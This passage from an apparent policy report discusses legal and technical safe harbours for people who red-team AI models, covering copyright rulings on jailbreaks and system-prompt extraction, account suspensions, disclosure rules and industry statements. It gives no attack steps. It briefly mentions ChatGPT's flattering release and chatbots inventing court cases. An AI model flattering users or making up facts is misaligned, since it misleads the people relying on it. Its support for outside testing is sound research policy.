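| Fine-tuning (further training) that weakens a model's safeguards | Safety training is unlikely to count as an access control, and harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident |

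Tim Boucher was afraid to open a second Midjourney account, but on the Office's reading, doing so wouldn't have broken this law. Most district courts that have ruled on similar conduct agree. The Office added that it wasn't approving the practice, and Midjourney could still have banned the second account.

NTIA, the federal agency that advises the Copyright Office on these exemptions, supported protecting AI research. It agreed that opening new accounts and getting around prompt limits are not circumvention, but it considers some jailbreaks to be circumvention, such as those that extract the hidden instructions a model has learned not to reveal. Those instructions can explain why a chatbot misbehaves, so extracting them is a useful test, and it would become much riskier if a court agreed with NTIA.

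The U.S. Copyright Office found no proof that Section 1201 had stopped any research. The petition's supporters had cited the safe-harbour paper by Longpre and colleagues, but the Office noted that the paper gave no specific example of a study dropped because of the law. The Office also quoted the paper's warning that legal protection wouldn't prevent account suspensions, and concluded that the real obstacle was companies' control of their platforms.

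Account suspensions limited one study in the evidence. Researchers testing jailbreaks on popular chatbots left Ernie, made by the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment and ran a smaller test on it instead. They said that Baidu had optimised Ernie for Chinese and that repeated failed jailbreaks got their accounts suspended. They tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots without reporting any trouble. This is only one case, and the language problem might have been enough to exclude Ernie anyway, but it is a documented example of suspensions leaving the public with less information about one company's model than about its competitors'.

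The Copyright Office worried that granting an exemption would imply that similar tests outside its scope were illegal, when they probably weren't. Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, said the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy around the proposed research", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the issue, as Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports.

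The Hacking Policy Council had asked for this kind of clarification. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says researchers may now have grounds to call a Section 1201 threat over a jailbreak "bogus". It warns that they probably still can't break encryption for AI research unrelated to security, and that the CFAA still applies.

The next set of exemptions will take effect in October 2027. Supporters of new exemptions have until December 7, 2026 to submit their first evidence, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). To do better than the last attempt, an AI petition would need at least one researcher willing to describe a study they abandoned because of Section 1201.

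### The promises Longpre and colleagues drafted

If companies' control of their platforms is the main obstacle, promises from the companies should help more than an exemption. Longpre and colleagues drafted a set of such promises in March 2024, seven months before the Office's decision.

Under their legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. In particular, it would:

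- make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act over circumvention;
- treat the research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws;
- waive any of its terms and usage policies that would forbid the research, but only for that purpose;
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if somebody else sues.

The last promise is a small burden for the company, but it could matter to an artist who shows that an image generator copies a film studio's characters and is then contacted by the studio's lawyers.

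The proposed technical safe harbour would commit a company to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. The company couldn't restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. It would run an access programme with independent and timely review, let people appeal account restrictions, and restore the accounts of researchers it had wrongly penalised.

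Both protections cover any model behaviour that the usage policy forbids, so they would apply to hate speech or dangerous medical advice as well as to security holes. In return, researchers would have to:

- test only systems within the policy's scope;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users;
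- stop as soon as they come across other people's private data, report it and delete their copies.

The 90-day period comes from software security and is poorly suited to some behavioural flaws. If a tester had reported ChatGPT's flattery on April 25, 2025, the day OpenAI finished releasing the flattering version, they could not have published the details until July 24, long after the company had withdrawn it. A safe harbour with a fixed waiting period could delay public reporting of such flaws more than having no safe harbour. Companies could avoid this by requiring confidentiality only for details that would help an attacker, as Transluce does in its policy.

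### Who would qualify

A company that wants to avoid suspending researchers' accounts needs a way to recognise researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve them. Each organisation would get its own API keys, the codes that identify who is sending prompts, and would be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues propose trying the scheme through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing resources with researchers. They warn that it could fail if companies chose only a few partners or left out their critics.

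The paper's appendix sketches a procedure that combines registration with appeals:

1. The researcher registers the project in advance, giving an institution, an API key, a timeline and the forbidden topics that the tests will touch on.
2. If the company's systems flag the account, staff look for a registration. If there isn't one, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is one, they check that the institution is on an agreed list, that the violations match the plan, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
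4. If they still have concerns, they can suspend the account and explain why to the researcher's supervisor.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, who should decide within a fixed period such as 30 days.

This proposal would work well for a doctoral student with a planned experiment. But it might have excluded Reid Southen, one of the paper's co-authors, who had no university affiliation when he tested Midjourney and posted his first results immediately. Most people who notice failures during ordinary use wouldn't qualify either, because they have no plan to register beforehand.

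Thirty days is also a long time to be locked out of an account. OpenAI took 11 days to restore log4j's account after the Samsung television research, without a safe harbour of this kind to follow.

### What companies did next

OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading a draft of the proposal. More than 350 people then signed an open letter in support, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024).

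Other changes have been smaller. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief based on the same work, reports that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Google may make an exception for scientific work, but it does not promise to restore anyone's account. OpenAI bans unsolicited testing, so researchers would be unwise to rely on the wording of its 2024 safe harbour without asking the company first.

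CyberScoop reports that Anthropic tells security researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That makes sense for a website vulnerability, where one demonstration is enough and more might expose someone's data. It would be a poor rule for behavioural flaws, because measuring a failure rate requires more than one answer.

AI companies could also adopt a clause from the safe harbour for GitHub's bug bounty. GitHub promises not to give a researcher's name to any other affected company unless the researcher agrees in writing. It shares other details only if that company commits not to take legal action. Such a clause would be useful when a jailbreak works on several companies' models and only one of them has promised not to sue.

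### HackerOne's standard wording

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a safe harbour that any of its customers can adopt, so that each company does not have to write its own and researchers do not have to compare different versions.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it or report the researcher, and to speak up for the researcher if someone else sues. The statement covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which clearly includes behavioural flaws. HackerOne's *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, the older version for software, mentions only security flaws.

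The statement offers researchers a legal safe harbour but, at most, a minimal technical one, since it does little to protect their accounts. Companies exempt researchers from conflicting terms of service "on a limited basis", which researchers might cite to contest a ban, but the statement does not cover suspensions, appeals or restoring accounts.

The statement also applies only to research that someone has "reported to us". Read literally, it doesn't protect a tester who looks for a fault, finds none and so has nothing to report, or one who goes straight to a newspaper. This wording is hard to reconcile with the warning in HackerOne's own guide that tying protection to the submission of a report creates uncertainty about the research that came before it.

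Adopting the statement doesn't change a programme's scope. A company could display the badge for AI research while its bounty still excludes jailbreaks and invented facts, and a researcher would have to read both the statement and the bounty's rules to learn what was safe. A company also can't authorise tests of anyone else's system. If an airline builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model, the airline's promise doesn't bind OpenAI.

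It's unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's safe-harbour statement for AI. The launch announcement names Anthropic, Uber and Goldman Sachs as customers, but not as adopters. New programmes get HackerOne's older statement automatically, whereas companies have to choose the AI one. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the older statement in only 171 (29%) of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account in May 2026. The company behind the count makes security tools and hasn't published its data, so the figure is a rough guide at best. If it's about right, the optional AI statement probably has far fewer adopters.

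### State laws that leave researchers out

American states have begun to regulate the largest AI developers, and a law could bind companies that will never offer a safe harbour voluntarily. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills from seven states. Four of them are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbour.

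Disclose.io, which campaigns for safe-harbour protections, was mainly concerned with people who use an AI model to test other software. Most of the bills require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks. A Michigan bill describes these as attacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", without distinguishing a criminal from a tester working with a client's consent.

The thresholds are far above any harm an authorised test would cause. Michigan's is more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Disclose.io accepts this but argues that developers will respond by blocking any request that looks like hacking, since nobody can tell from one prompt how the attack would end. It presents this as an inference. AI companies were refusing such requests before any of the bills existed, so it would be hard to tell how many more refusals the laws had caused.

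Connecticut's law has the most helpful wording. It defines a cyberattack as access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" that damages or blocks data or systems. Testing with the owner's permission therefore isn't a cyberattack, and the law doesn't require the developer to plan for it as one. The developer may still treat the tester's prompts as misuse and close the account.

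The definition would help someone testing the AI model itself even less, because that person's authorisation depends on the developer's terms, which are the rules that caused the problem. To help, a legislature would have to say that a company can't withhold authorisation from good-faith research, or that it can't ban people for doing it.

### Europe's code and Britain's authorised testers

The EU has come closer to a safe harbour. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary and helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to give independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. Evaluators have to protect user data and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more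 than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

That is about half the delay in the American proposal, and the promise covers bans as well as lawsuits. However, it applies to evaluators the company has admitted, and the code focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons. A hobbyist complaining that ChatGPT had invented court cases would struggle to rely on it.

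No company can protect a tester from criminal law. This matters most for sexual images of children, which are illegal to create in many countries even with AI. In those countries, anyone who tests whether a model will produce them commits a crime if it does. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments give clear guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, provide their own safe harbours. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let ministers authorise particular AI developers and child-safety organisations to run such tests.

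A short list of approved testers is easier to justify here than anywhere else, because few people would want an exemption that anybody could claim after police found the images on their computer. The drawback is that the public has to rely on a handful of organisations to find these failures and tell people about them.

### Attackers, reviewers and filters

Companies might fear that attackers would claim the protection of a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues propose judging testers by their conduct afterwards, which would deny protection to a criminal who never reported the flaw. This addresses the concern well for lawsuits, which start after the event. It works less well for account closures, because a company closes an account to stop misuse that may still be going on, and waiting for a review would give an attacker more time. The procedure in the appendix mostly avoids this problem by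 letting the company suspend the account first, but it leaves an honest researcher locked out until somebody reviews the case.

Reviewing those cases could also restore some dangerous accounts. Suppose 2,000 banned users claim to be researchers and 100 of them really are. Reviewers are right 95% of the time about both groups. They would restore

0.95 × 100 = 95 researchers

0.05 × 1,900 = 95 others

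Half of the restored accounts would belong to people who had lied, and the reviews would take 1,000 hours at half an hour each. If the company considered only people who had registered in advance, 80 of the researchers and 70 of the others, reviewers would restore 76 researchers and three or four others in 75 hours. Registration would greatly reduce both the review time and the share of accounts restored to people who had lied, but 20 genuine researchers would not be considered.

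Registration won't settle the hardest cases. In Anthropic's chikungunya example, a university could have confirmed who the applicants were without knowing what the military institute would do with the results. Longpre and colleagues themselves call for more research on whether the benefits of safe harbours outweigh the added risk of misuse.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as good faith. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta had clauses reserving that decision for themselves, and Longpre and colleagues consider removing such clauses the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. HackerOne agrees that a company shouldn't decide alone or withdraw protection retroactively, and suggests that the company and the researcher look to best practices if they disagree. Neither point appears in the short statement that companies adopt. Best practices are also much better established for software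 than for AI. An independent reviewer would be fairer, but only if the company had agreed in advance to accept the reviewer's decision.

Even a sincere safe-harbour promise may have no effect on a misuse classifier, the automated system that flags suspicious prompts and accounts. The Codex blocks of October 2026, for example, stopped reverse engineering that OpenAI didn't prohibit. A company's lawyers can adopt HackerOne's statement by changing a setting on a web page, but someone else then has to connect the classifier to a list of protected researchers, or at least make sure that a person reads the researchers' appeals.

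Separate API keys for approved researchers would make a safe harbour fairly simple to run. But many of the failures that worry the public happen in consumer apps such as ChatGPT. A researcher whose API key was protected but whose ChatGPT account was not would have good reason to test the model through the API, which fewer people use.

### Whether safe harbours lead to more reports

The best argument for a safe harbour would be evidence that people reported more flaws after a company adopted one. HackerOne promises "higher-quality testing and stronger outcomes" from its AI safe harbour, but its announcement gives no figures on what happened after it introduced its software safe harbour in 2022.

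The software surveys give some reason to expect that a promise not to sue would have a modest effect. In NTIA's survey, fear of legal threats was common, but nearly all the researchers usually coordinated disclosure anyway. Such a promise can't do much for people who already report what they find. It could do more for those who had never started testing. A technical safe harbour might help AI researchers even more, because they have more reason to worry about losing their accounts than about being sued.

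A simple count before and after adoption would be misleading, particularly in 2026, when AI tools flooded bounty programmes with reports. A better method is to compare companies that adopted a safe harbour with similar ones that didn't. Suppose the adopters' confirmed reports rise from 40 to 60 a year and the others' rise from 40 to 52. The safe harbour would then account for at most

(60 − 40) − (52 − 40) = 8

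extra reports a year, not 20. Even those eight might have another cause, because a company that adopts a safe harbour has probably also become more welcoming in other ways, such as by answering its email.

HackerOne has the records to make this comparison for software safe harbours. A comparison for AI would need to count behavioural flaws separately from security flaws and include how many reports eventually became public. If a safe harbour doubled private reports but kept them all confidential, it would help companies fix their models, but the public would learn nothing new.
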